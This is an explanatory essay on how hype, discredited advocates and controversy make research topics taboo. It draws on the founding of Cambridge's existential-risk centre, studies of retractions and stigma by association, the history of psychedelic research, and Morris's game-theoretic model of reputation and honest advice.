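# How hype, discredited advocates and controversy make research topics taboo

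## What it means for a research topic to be taboo

A research topic is taboo when capable people avoid it because being seen to take it seriously would damage their reputation, regardless of the evidence. The avoidance may start with a disreputable advocate, an unfulfilled promise or a political quarrel, and it can continue long after the original cause has gone. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists study it mostly through interviews, surveys and case histories, because there is no register of the experiments that scientists decided not to run.

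In the spring of 2012 the philosopher Huw Price was discussing plans for a research centre at Cambridge with Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the software engineers behind Skype. The centre would study how technology might wipe out humanity. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling Rees that some of its subjects had a poor reputation and struck people as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said the project mattered for that reason, since serious risks might be neglected because of how they sounded.

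Price had become interested in artificial intelligence. *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013) describes a taxi ride he shared with Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price had not seen a strong case for quite that much pessimism, but he was impressed to hear it from someone with such a solid record in the software business. Tallinn's reputation thus gave his view some of the weight that an argument would have given it.

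The founders wanted to do the same thing on a larger scale. They planned to use Cambridge's reputation, and that of their supporters, as what Price calls a "reputational counterweight", to make neglected risks respectable enough for someone to find out which needed attention and which could safely be ignored. They named their organisation the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's website gives much the same history and lists Stephen Hawking among the early advisers.

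Price gave his fullest account of the conversation ten years later, and he is not a neutral witness, but he stated his aim publicly from the start. Hui (2012) reported in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* that Price said people tended to treat the danger from AI as "a flakey concern", and that he hoped to push it forward among respectable scientists. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, he added that if some of the risks were real, it would be dangerous in itself to leave them outside serious investigation for "sociological reasons".

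### A test, and four things that resemble a taboo

A research topic is taboo when being seen to investigate it damages a researcher's reputation. A physicist can privately give a fringe claim a one-in-fifty chance of being true without harm, but her reputation suffers once her colleagues learn that she has read the papers or run the experiment, whether or not she found anything.

One way to test whether a topic is taboo is to imagine that a competent researcher has finished a careful new study of it. Would people in neighbouring fields read the study? Would the researcher lose invitations, grants or jobs for having done it? The second question matters more, because a study can find many readers and still ruin its author's career.

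In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) report a survey of 470 professors from late 2021. They asked whether the social sciences contain conclusions that have some empirical support but that nobody can defend with evidence without being punished, formally or informally. On a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely), the average answer was 67. The professors also rated how strongly their profession should discourage scholars from testing each of ten contested conclusions, and those averages ranged only from about 6 to 23. On the whole, they expected people to be punished for mentioning evidence but had little wish to stop anyone from collecting it. Only about one in ten of the professors invited took part, and their answers show what penalties they expected, which may differ from those people actually suffer. The survey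 also covered conclusions rather than whole topics, and a conclusion can be taboo within a respectable topic.

A taboo is hardest to tell apart from a question that researchers dropped because the evidence went against it. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, define scientific censorship as obstructing an idea for reasons other than low scientific quality, so rejecting a paper for failing the ordinary standards is not censorship. But reviewers exaggerate the flaws in work whose conclusion they dislike, often without noticing, and researchers whose work is weak sincerely believe that someone has silenced them. People disagree about whether cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature, is taboo or was dropped because of the evidence. Price blames its reputation for keeping physicists away, while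 *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, points out that nobody has detected the gamma rays that the process ought to produce.

An experiment can sometimes show whether a study was rejected for its quality or for the conclusion it might reach, by holding the work constant and changing only the possible conclusion. Stephen Ceci and colleagues did this with ethics boards, the committees that approve studies on human subjects. Some boards received a proposal to test for discrimination against white men, and others received an otherwise identical proposal about women and minorities. Clark and colleagues report that the boards were more likely to reject the proposal about white men, and that they gave respectable reasons, such as small sample size, which they applied inconsistently. A single rejected author has no such comparison,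 so individual complaints of suppression are hard to check.

Legal restrictions on research are easier to recognise than taboos because they are written down. For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Kempner, Perlis and Merz interviewed 41 American scientists, in fields from neuroscience to computer science, about limits on what they could study. CBS News reported that half felt constrained by formal limits, such as the ban then in force on federal money for most embryonic stem-cell research. More than half described informal or unspoken rules. The sample is far too small to give a rate for science as a whole, and the interviewers had asked people to think of such cases. Formal rules are visible and voters can change them, as HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* notes, but a legislature cannot repeal informal ones.

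Secrecy is nearly the opposite of a taboo, since people keep a result secret because they take it seriously. When virologists altered the H5N1 influenza virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals, people argued over whether to publish something that might serve as a weapon. *Scientometric analyses of studies on the role of innate variation* cites this case as an example of "forbidden knowledge". Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, use that phrase broadly, for anything "too sensitive, dangerous, or taboo to produce". Secrecy and taboo overlap when researchers shun a finding for fear of what other people will do with it, a motive that Clark and colleagues think is common.

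Lack of interest is different from taboo. Scholars routinely pass over ideas they find dull, and the resulting gap in the literature can look much like suppression. But a researcher who publishes a careful study on a dull subject will not lose friends over it, though she may find no readers.

### Where a bad name comes from, and who enforces it

A topic can get a bad reputation from its advocates. In a 1994 essay, the physicist David Goodstein wrote that cold fusion had become "a pariah field" in which crackpots flourished, which made things worse for anyone attempting serious work there. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) quotes the essay at length.

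Broken promises also make research topics taboo. Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the attempt to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people, such as reasoning, understanding language or recognising what is in a picture. An AI winter is a period in which funding for this research and confidence in it fall sharply. The late 1980s and 1990s are the undisputed example. In 2013, Price was still answering people who dismissed the danger from intelligent machines because AI had failed to live up to its hype.

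Sometimes a political party also takes a side on a research topic. Joanna Kempner, in *The Chilling Effect* (2008), records that the Republican Study Committee, a group in the US Congress, included in its platform the elimination of federal health-research grants on topics it considered "unworthy" of taxpayers' money.

A researcher's own colleagues often enforce a topic's bad name, and they may mean well. Mentors and heads of department warn that a line of work could damage a career, which Clark and colleagues class as a possible form of "benevolent censorship". Reviewers, editors, hiring committees and funders can also enforce it through their decisions about what is published, who is hired and what is funded. For example, a physicist on the committee for an annual collection of Australian science writing vetoed Price's essay on cold fusion. Sometimes officials need only voice concerns.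 Kempner reports in *The Chilling Effect* that after federal funders did so, the administrators of POPLINE, a publicly funded database at Johns Hopkins University, removed "abortion" as a search term.

None of these people has to believe the topic is worthless. An editor may find a paper interesting but still worry that readers will think less of the journal for printing it.

### Why scientists need filters, and when the filters cost too much

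Scientists can be open-minded only up to a point, because there is too much to read and most unconventional claims are wrong. If one fringe claim in two hundred is right and checking a claim properly takes a week, a scientist who checked every one would work full-time for nearly four years per discovery. So scientists rely on quick signs: who is making the claim, where it appeared, how badly it conflicts with what they already know, and whether people they trust have paid attention to it. These signs can be far better than no filter, but they are crude. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment in which scholars were more likely to reject a paper under a little-known name than the identical paper under a prominent one.

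Price accepts that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have won out, and he calls reputation indispensable to quality control in science. He also accepts that when a good idea is occasionally dismissed, the mistake usually gets corrected. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed for their idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it. But patients would presumably have had better treatment sooner if doctors had listened, and Price's complaint begins with that delay. If the dismissed idea is a warning about a catastrophe, the correction may come too late.

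In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that investigating a false warning wastes some time and money, while dismissing a true one may lead to much greater losses. He takes the underlying principle from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observes that people already set standards of proof elsewhere according to the consequences of error. An emergency room accepts many false alarms so that it misses as few heart attacks as possible, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts few innocent ones. Both standards are appropriate because the consequences of each kind of error differ between the two settings.

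Price states the rule in words, but it is ordinary expected-cost arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is right, *L* the loss if it is right and nobody acts, *r* the chance that investigating a true warning would avert the loss, and *C* the cost of investigating. Investigating is worthwhile when *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds *C*, so *p* must exceed *C*/(*rL*). Suppose the investigation costs a million dollars and *r* is one in ten. If the possible loss is a hundred million dollars, the warning needs a 10 per cent chance of being right to be worth investigating. If the loss is a trillion dollars, one chance in 100,000 is enough. A scientist who applies the same reflexive scepticism to both warnings is making a mistake in the second case, even if she judges the odds very well.

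Price gives the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as an example of people with authority getting this wrong. Engineers at the company that supplied the shuttle's booster seals warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and argued for hours against launching. A NASA official replied that he was "appalled" by their recommendation. NASA launched anyway, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the risk at about 1 in 100.

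Messinger and colleagues extend the rule to gatekeeping in general. The more harm a wrongful exclusion could do, they argue, the lower the bar should be for keeping a claim under discussion. They count missed benefits as harm, so ignoring a possible source of cheap clean energy would qualify. The argument is weaker here than in the catastrophe case, since almost any fringe inventor can promise enormous benefits.

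The same worry applies to warnings, and philosophers call it Pascal's mugging. If a big enough disaster can make a tiny probability matter, then anyone can demand attention by describing a big enough disaster, and improbable warnings are no longer filtered out. Price calls this a reasonable point. He answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that in the case of AI, experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. He also grants that time and money are limited, so some warnings will have to take priority over others.

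That argument seems sound as a defence of taking AI risk seriously in 2024, when leading computer scientists were among those worried. It is less useful for a topic that is still taboo. Qualified people have mostly avoided such a topic, those who got involved have lost credibility for it, and an outsider looking for expert opinion will find either very little or a confident dismissal from people who never examined the question. The calculation above is also different for an individual scientist, because a wasted investigation damages her own reputation, while the harm from a neglected warning falls on everybody.

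## How discredit passes from people to a topic

A researcher who takes up a disreputable topic can lose standing even when all her colleagues reason carefully. Most of them will never read her papers, but they know what she works on, and they may know that the topic attracts more than its share of cranks. If unreliable people are more likely than reliable ones to take it up, her choice of topic is some evidence that she is unreliable too.

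Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the size of the effect. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real field. Take 4,000 researchers, of whom 5 per cent are unreliable. Suppose that 40 per cent of the unreliable ones take up the topic, but only 2 per cent of the reliable ones. The field then contains 80 unreliable people and 76 reliable ones. An observer who meets one of them, and knows nothing else about that person, should put the chance of unreliability at 80 in 156. With U for "unreliable" and T for "works on the topic":

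P(U|T) = (0.40 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

Before hearing about the topic, the observer would have said 5 per cent.

Reliable researchers can make the same calculation. Some will decide that they don't want to work under a 50 per cent suspicion of being unreliable, and will leave the topic or never start. If their rate of entry halves to 1 per cent, 38 reliable people remain beside the same 80 unreliable ones, and the suspicion of each of them rises to 68 per cent. The 38 then have a stronger reason to leave than their former colleagues had. If half of them go, the suspicion rises to 81 per cent.

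| Reliable researchers who take up the topic | Reliable people in the field | Unreliable people in the field | Chance that a member is unreliable | Same chance for a member with a strong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76 | 80 | 51% | 5% |
| 1% | 38 | 80 | 68% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 19 | 80 | 81% | 17% |

Everyone in this example has behaved sensibly, but nobody has learned anything about whether the topic's central claim is true. Price calls such a field a "reputation trap". Outsiders stay away from it, and nobody believes the insiders. People who privately think its bad reputation is undeserved may also keep quiet, because defending the field looks a lot like joining it.

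The last column of the table shows how a good record can break the spiral. Suppose a researcher has a record twenty times as common among reliable people as among unreliable ones. In the first row, that record exactly cancels the effect of the topic, and the observer's suspicion returns to 5 per cent. Jaan Tallinn's career in software had a similar effect on Price in the taxi. The protection weakens as more reliable people leave the topic, but even in the last row it reduces the suspicion from 81 to 17 per cent. A young researcher with no record lacks this protection, so a disreputable topic damages her reputation far more than it damages an eminent professor's.

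Real observers can also make mistakes that the arithmetic leaves out. They have to guess the rates of entry, and they will probably guess from the people they have heard of, who in a disreputable field are often its loudest cranks. They may also conclude that a claim is false because the people making it are unreliable. If unreliable people back claims more or less regardless of the evidence, their support should leave a claim as probable as it was before. The absence of reliable people would count against a claim if they had looked into it and given up, but in the spiral they left because other reliable people were leaving. People can also draw the same conclusion from a politician's support for a claim, as happened with Donald Trump and the origin of COVID-19.

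### Research close to a retracted paper

Nobody has followed a field through the whole spiral and counted its reliable and unreliable entrants. Economists have measured something smaller using retractions, which are formal withdrawals of papers by their journals or authors.

In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang reported that his team had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. The paper was retracted within a year, and findings of fraud followed. South Korea cut its investment in stem-cell research for five years, and some researchers elsewhere abandoned the field. In late 2007 a Harvard group showed that some of the team's lesser claims contained useful insights into other ways of making stem cells.

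Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, start from this case and measure how far such damage spreads. They collected 1,104 retracted papers in the life sciences. For each one, they found earlier papers on the same narrow subject using a search algorithm in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers, that relies on keywords assigned by professional indexers. They excluded any paper that shared an author with the retracted one. As controls, they used the papers immediately before and after each related paper in the same journal issue, and they compared how citations to the two groups changed after the retraction.

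Citations to the related papers fell by 5.7 per cent relative to the controls, and the gap was still widening ten years later. That fall was small compared with the roughly 69 per cent fall in citations to the retracted papers, but a paper retracted for invalid results had about sixty related papers on average. Citations to related papers did not fall where the reason for the retraction cast no doubt on the results, as with most cases of plagiarism or a publisher printing the same article twice.

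New work in these fields declined more. Fields where a retraction left the results worthless had an estimated 27 per cent fewer new papers a year than comparable fields. The number of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, fell by about 68 per cent, and the money by about 74 per cent. The funding figures probably overstate how much the NIH itself cut back, because Azoulay and colleagues could count a grant only if a later paper in the field acknowledged it, and there were fewer papers.

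Scientists who leave a field after a retraction might be right to do so, because a retraction can teach them that the field has less to offer than they thought. Jan-Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published spectacular results on transistors made from organic materials, but the results turned out to be fraudulent. Later attempts suggested that the effect could not be achieved with his materials, so physicists who dropped that line of work lost nothing.

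Two comparisons suggest that fear for one's reputation also plays a part. When a retracted paper's results were worthless, related papers lost 7.8 per cent of their citations if the cause was deliberate deception, and on average none if it was an honest mistake. Contamination can invalidate a result as thoroughly as fabrication, so readers who only wanted to know which findings still stood should have treated the two alike. The second comparison is between academics and scientists in companies, who presumably worry less about what professors think of them. Company scientists cut their citations of the retracted papers as sharply as academics did, but barely changed how often they cited the related papers, which academics cited about 5 per cent less.

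Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison between fraud and error. Fraud in one paper may be a sign of undiscovered fraud in others, or that nobody can get results in the field honestly. But they point out that the loss was greatest in "hot" fields, which have an unusually high share of recent papers (14.4 per cent, against 3.4 per cent elsewhere), and where one would least expect the ideas to have run out. They still can't rule out that scientists were learning something real about the field. The contrast between companies and universities seems to me better evidence, because both groups had the same retraction notice to learn from. Joshua Krieger, one of the economists, argued in Dizikes (2014), *Retracted papers needlessly stigmatize and jeopardize solid research in related fields*, that funders should be more cautious about abandoning a field after a case of misconduct.

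### Former collaborators

Stigma by association is a loss of standing that someone suffers, through no fault of their own, because of a link to a discredited person. Hussinger and Pellens (2019), in *Guilt by association*, cite the example of Hollywood's anti-communist blacklist. After someone was blacklisted, actors who had merely worked with that person beforehand were significantly less likely to get film roles, even though they couldn't have known what they were associating themselves with.

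Hussinger and Pellens looked for the same thing in science. They took 36 cases in which the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded health research, had published a finding of guilt between 1993 and 2008. They identified 856 people who had written papers with the guilty scientists in the previous five years but had not worked on the fraudulent ones. They excluded everything these people had written with the guilty scientists, and compared them with 1,149 collaborators of scientists who held similar NIH grants and had no such scandal.

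After the misconduct findings came out, papers by the culprits' former collaborators drew 8 to 9 per cent fewer citations than those of the comparison group. The collaborators published as much as before, so a fall in output doesn't explain the loss. A loss also remained after Hussinger and Pellens subtracted the most citations that the culprits could plausibly have supplied, so losing the culprits' own citations doesn't fully explain it either. The drop began a year before the official findings appeared, and Hussinger and Pellens suspect that rumours were the cause.

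The least-cited quarter of the collaborators lost 34 per cent of their citations, the next quarter 20 per cent and the third about 11 per cent, while the most-cited quarter had no significant loss. This roughly matches the Bayes example, since observers had plenty of other evidence about the well-known collaborators and little about the obscure ones. Eminence doesn't seem to protect scientists who retract a paper themselves, since the retraction is direct evidence about them. They lose about 10 per cent of the citations to their other work, and prominent ones lose nearly 20 per cent, according to Mika in *Retractions Damage Scientists’ Reputations*.

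Herding can make the effect worse. As Hussinger and Pellens note, a scientist who sees others avoiding someone's work may conclude that the others know something, and avoid it too. The next observer then sees one more person staying away, though nobody has any new information. Hussinger and Pellens also note that a researcher who exposes a collaborator's fraud can expect to lose standing by association, which gives her a reason to say nothing.

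Newer studies mostly follow individual scientists rather than fields, and their findings don't all agree. Widmann, Rose and Chugunova, in *Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research* (2025), studied scientists at American universities whose sexual misconduct became public. Other researchers then cited these scientists' earlier work less. A finding of harassment gives no reason to doubt a measurement published years earlier, so the researchers were reacting to the person, whether to punish him or to protect themselves. Those closer to the accused in the co-author network reacted more strongly. Among the closest, men reacted more strongly than women, and Widmann and colleagues suggest the men felt a greater need to dissociate themselves.

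UC San Diego's *Scholars Accused of Sexual Misconduct Are Cited Less* (2025) describes another comparison, which also found that scholars lost citations after being accused of sexual misconduct, but found no significant loss for those accused of scientific misconduct. Times Higher Education's *Fewer citations after sex misconduct claims, not research fraud* (2025) reports that each group had only 15 scholars, each with five comparison scholars. A sample that small could easily miss a loss of 10 per cent, so the result does not necessarily contradict the retraction studies.

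*Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) provides the best evidence that discredit often fails to spread. Of the retracted authors who had stopped publishing, 45.9 per cent stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before, and those who left around then were less experienced than those who stayed. But authors who continued publishing kept more of their collaborators, and gained more new ones, than similar authors without a retraction, though they may already have had the most loyal colleagues. Authors were more likely to leave when their retraction got more attention, but about 64 per cent of the retracted papers never drew any online attention.

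*The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network* (Sharma and Mukherjee, 2023) goes further and concludes that stigma rarely affects whom a retracted author works with. It found that authors with a retraction had about 25 collaborators on average, while their co-authors without one had about 20. I doubt this shows much, because prolific scientists have both more collaborators and more papers that might be retracted, and the study did not match the two groups for productivity.

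### Timothy Leary and the psychedelic drugs

LSD reached the United States in 1949 and became a promising subject in psychiatry over the next decade. Researchers tried it as an antidepressant, as an aid in treating schizophrenia and as a way to study a temporary "model psychosis". Psychotherapists mainly gave either small doses to aid ordinary psychoanalysis or a single very large dose, hoping that the experience itself would change the patient. Some researchers reported success in half of their patients with chronic alcoholism, according to the bookseller Woodslane's description of *The Trials of Psychedelic Therapy*, a history by Matthew Oram.

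Timothy Leary, a psychologist at Harvard, came late to psychedelic research. In 1960 he began studying psilocybin, the main psychoactive compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms. His team gave it to 32 inmates of a prison in Concord, Massachusetts, and reported that fewer of them than expected returned to prison after release. Other psychologists at Harvard complained that Leary and his colleague Richard Alpert ran their experiments loosely and took the drug with their subjects. In 1963 Harvard dismissed them both, Alpert for giving psilocybin to an undergraduate and Leary for failing to teach his classes. Leary then became the country's most famous advocate of psychedelics and told young Americans to "turn on, tune in, drop out".

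Timothy Leary's critics had a point about the science. Rick Doblin, himself a campaigner for psychedelic research, traced the records of the prisoners in Leary's experiment decades later and concluded in 1998 that the claimed effect on reoffending was an error.

The usual account is that Leary and the counterculture discredited psychedelic drugs, and the government then restricted them, ending a promising line of medical research. The dates seem to fit. Research on LSD psychotherapy began to decline in 1963. In 1965 Congress restricted LSD to government-approved research, though it exempted personal possession, and research dropped steeply in 1966. Congress made possession a crime in 1968 and in 1970 placed LSD in Schedule I, the most restrictive legal category, alongside heroin. The historian Steven Novak has argued that the government shut the research down on purpose.

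Oram (2014) argues in *Efficacy and Enlightenment* that difficulties within research on LSD therapy did as much as the controversy to end it. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed the Kefauver Harris Amendments, which required manufacturers to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked before selling it. Such trials are designed to isolate the effect of the drug from everything else, but LSD therapists thought the drug worked by setting off a psychological treatment in which the therapist and the preparation also mattered. Convincing placebo comparisons were also hard to run, because patients who have taken a large dose of LSD usually know it. The researchers had impressive reports of recovery, but they struggled to produce the proof that was now legally required.

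Oram went through the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. *Prohibited or regulated?* (Oram, 2016) concludes that the government never prohibited LSD research and that the FDA supported it more than people have recognised. The research nevertheless stopped completely in the mid-1970s.

The timing can't settle the argument, because the first full year under the new rules was also the year Harvard dismissed Leary. The files are good evidence against a deliberate shutdown by the FDA, but much weaker evidence about the role of reputation. A psychiatrist who decided that LSD would harm his career had no reason to write to the FDA about it. Oram claims in the 2014 article that research difficulties played an "equal role", which is consistent with the controversy also having played a large part. An account of his work from the University of Calgary says the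 drugs' association with the counterculture and the anti-war movement contributed to the 1970 law.

The testing rules probably explain why LSD never became an approved medicine in the 1960s and partly justify psychiatrists' loss of interest. Their patients had other treatments to try, and LSD had not passed the test now required of every new drug. But a treatment that hasn't been proven to work may still work, and the rules don't explain nearly as well why hardly anyone designed a better trial over the following two decades, when researchers went on testing other psychiatric drugs under the same law. Schedule I and the drugs' bad reputation probably explain more of that.

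Research on psychedelics in people resumed on a small scale in the 1990s. In 2006 Roland Griffiths of Johns Hopkins University published a double-blind study of psilocybin in healthy volunteers, which helped make the subject respectable again. Griffiths had spent decades on conventional research into caffeine and addictive drugs, so colleagues who knew that work had good evidence that he was reliable and didn't have to judge him by the people associated with psilocybin in the 1960s.

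Companies followed and ran into the problem Oram describes. In 2024 the FDA rejected MDMA (ecstasy) as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, saying there was too little data to show it was safe and effective. The following year Compass Pathways reported the first of two large trials of psilocybin, in 258 adults whose depression had not responded to at least two other treatments. After six weeks, patients who had taken a single dose scored 3.6 points better than those on placebo on a 60-point depression scale. Investors had hoped for five points, and the shares fell by as much as 45 per cent, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Compass’ psychedelic drug to treat depression meets goal in trial* (2025). Guy Goodwin, the company's chief medical officer, said a massive difference would only have made people distrust the placebo comparison, since participants can often tell what they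 have taken.

The second trial compared two full doses with two tiny ones and found a difference of 3.8 points. BioSpace's *Compass’ Psychedelic Shows Durability ‘In Spades’ as Path to FDA Clears* (2026) reports that the benefit lasted at least 26 weeks and that a few patients on the full dose had suicidal thoughts. These results are modest compared with the recoveries that enthusiasts described in the 1950s, but they come from the kind of trial that the earlier researchers never completed convincingly.

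In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up access to psychedelics, and the FDA issued its final guidance on how to test them, including advice on keeping patients from guessing which drug they have taken. BioSpace's *Final psychedelics guidance suggests FDA is 'receptive' to helping companies succeed* (2026) notes that the administration's enthusiasm has alarmed some scientists, who think people are exaggerating the benefits.

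*Compass Submits Psilocybin Depression Drug To FDA* (Reisman, 2026) reported that Compass announced its application for psilocybin on 9 November 2026. The company had been counting on a voucher scheme to cut the review to a month or two. Reports days later said the FDA had shelved the scheme, although a government spokesperson said it was continuing. *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) puts a standard review at 10 to 12 months. If the FDA approves the drug, it will be the first classic psychedelic approved as a medicine in the United States. Psilocybin is still in Schedule I, so federal drug enforcement officials and the states would also have to reclassify it before Compass could sell it.

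## Why informed people stay silent

People outside a disreputable field may still know something about it. A physicist may have read the papers in private, or a civil servant may have concluded that an unfashionable danger is real. Such people often keep quiet because listeners draw conclusions from an opinion about the speaker as well as the subject.

Suppose a minister asks an expert about a possible danger, and 30 per cent of experts are biased and will say the risk is real whatever the evidence. Honest experts say so only when their evidence points that way, which is half the time. Out of 100 experts, 30 biased and 35 honest ones will say the risk is real, so the chance that an expert who says this is biased is 30 in 65, or 46 per cent. The 35 experts who deny the risk are all honest. An honest expert with evidence of the danger would therefore raise the minister's suspicion that she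 is biased from 30 to 46 per cent by reporting it, but could reduce that suspicion to zero by falsely denying the risk.

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analysed what happens when an expert and a listener both understand that honest advice can damage the expert's reputation. His main example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Racists would say the same, so her honest advice makes her look racist. He also mentions a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism.

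### Morris's model

An adviser and a decision maker play two rounds. In each, the state of the world is either 1 (say, the risk is real) or 0 (it isn't), with equal probability. The adviser sees a signal that is correct with probability γ, between a half and one, and then announces 0 or 1. Neither announcement carries a direct penalty, and nobody can check what she saw.

The decision maker then chooses an action *a*, such as how much to spend on precautions. His loss is the square of the distance between *a* and the true state, so his best choice is to set *a* equal to the probability he gives to state 1. An honest adviser shares his goal, while a biased one always wants *a* to be as high as possible. After the decision, the decision maker learns the true state and revises his opinion of the adviser, and they play again with a new question.

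With ω for the true state and subscripts for the two rounds, the payoffs are:

Honest adviser: −x₁(a₁ − ω₁)² − x₂(a₂ − ω₂)²

Biased adviser: y₁a₁ + y₂a₂

The weights x and y measure how much each round matters to the adviser. She cares about her reputation only because a decision maker who distrusts her will ignore her in the second round, since her payoffs don't include vanity or salary.

In that last round she has no reputation left to protect, so an honest adviser reports her signal and a biased one announces 1. The first round is harder. A biased adviser who sees a 1 announces it, but when she sees a 0 she may sometimes admit it in order to look honest. Let ν be the probability that she announces 1 anyway, and let λ be the decision maker's initial belief that the adviser is honest. If honest advisers always tell the truth, Bayes' rule gives his belief afterwards:

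- She announced 1 and was right: λγ / (λγ + (1 − λ)[γ + (1 − γ)ν])
- She announced 1 and was wrong: λ(1 − γ) / (λ(1 − γ) + (1 − λ)[1 − γ + γν])
- She announced 0: λ / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − ν))

The table applies these formulas to the minister's experts. The initial suspicion of bias is 30 per cent, and signals are right three times in four.

| How often biased advisers announce the risk after seeing no sign of it | Suspicion if she announced the risk and it was real | Suspicion if she announced the risk and it was not real | Suspicion if she denied the risk |
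|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 36% | 63% | 0% |
| Half the time | 33% | 52% | 18% |

An adviser who warns of a real risk ends up more suspect than before she spoke, even after events prove her right. Biased advisers in the top row announce every real risk, because they announce everything, while honest ones miss a quarter of them. A correct warning is therefore still slightly more typical of a biased adviser. Denying the risk improves her reputation even if the risk turns out to be real. Morris proves that this pattern holds in every equilibrium in which the announcements carry any information. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies that neither player would want to change alone.)

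With the figures in the top row, Morris's formulas imply that an honest adviser can keep telling the truth unless the second decision matters about 21 times as much as the first. One future decision is unlikely to matter that much, but a young expert may expect to give advice for decades. Morris also shows that his first-round results hold whatever the reason for wanting a good reputation. An adviser who fears for her job or promotion may reach the threshold much sooner.

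If an adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. Honest advisers begin to deny some risks they have seen evidence for. Warnings then come less often from honest people, so giving one damages the speaker's reputation more. A denial also becomes less informative, so the decision maker gives it less weight, and a false denial does less harm to his decision. Both changes make lying more attractive to an honest adviser. Biased advisers also lose their reason to speak up, since a warning now damages their reputations more and persuades nobody. In the end, what advisers say has nothing to do with what they saw, and the decision maker ignores it.

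Morris can guarantee this collapse only when the present decision matters little compared with future ones, so in his model it occurs where it does the least harm. But the model assumes that the adviser cares about the present decision as much as the public does. A scientist whose own career is at risk may keep quiet even when the stakes for the public are enormous.

But suspicion also gives biased advisers a reason to behave better and helps the decision maker learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these gains can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. When honest advisers still tell the truth, the decision maker is better off keeping track of reputations.

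### Where the model fits science

Morris assumes that everyone knows which way a biased adviser leans. If some lean towards 1 and others equally towards 0, neither announcement looks suspicious and honest advisers can tell the truth, at least when those are the only options. With more options, he expects honest advisers to choose the middle ones. Many scientific disputes have partisans on both sides, which partly protects honest people from suspicion, but a taboo topic usually has conspicuous enthusiasts on only one side.

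The assumption that fits science least is that nobody can verify what the adviser saw. It suits an expert's judgement of how likely a catastrophe is, but not an experiment that other laboratories can repeat. If an adviser can prove what she saw, concern for her reputation can encourage her to be honest.

A researcher who has proof may still choose not to publish it. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach 2025) changes Morris's model so that an adviser can withhold evidence but cannot fabricate it. Suppose that 60 per cent of biased researchers would come across a certain kind of finding, because they look for it, but only 20 per cent of honest researchers would. If everyone published what they found, readers who initially put the chance that a researcher is biased at 30 per cent would raise it to 56 per cent if she published the finding and lower it to 18 per cent if she had nothing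 to report. Both biased and honest researchers will then suppress the finding if they care enough about appearing unbiased. Orzach's example is the economist Roland Fryer, who found no racial disparities in the most serious police use of force. Fryer says Harvard colleagues told him not to publish because it would ruin his career.

Orzach proposes that researchers commit to what they will report before they see the data. About a third of economists who run randomised trials already file a plan saying which outcomes they will report. If a journal or sponsor enforces the plan, a researcher who publishes an awkward result appears to be meeting an obligation, and only hiding it looks like a choice. But Orzach assumes that each kind of researcher obtains the evidence at a fixed rate. A pre-registered plan does little to protect a researcher whose colleagues will think less of her for running the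 experiment at all.

In Morris's model, the truth also comes out at the end of each round. Scientists may wait decades for it, and in the meantime their colleagues can't tell correct warnings from mistaken ones, so the suspicion of 46 per cent falls on everyone who gave a warning.

### Private curiosity about UFOs

Surveys about unidentified flying objects (UFOs) give some idea of how much private interest and public behaviour can differ. In the 1970s the physicist Peter Sturrock surveyed members of the American Astronomical Society and received 1,356 replies. *The New Science of Unidentified Aerospace-Undersea Phenomena (UAP)* (2025) reports that 23 per cent of respondents thought UFOs should certainly be studied and 30 per cent thought they probably should be, while 20 per cent leaned against or opposed studying them. Astronomers nevertheless did not make UFOs an ordinary research subject.

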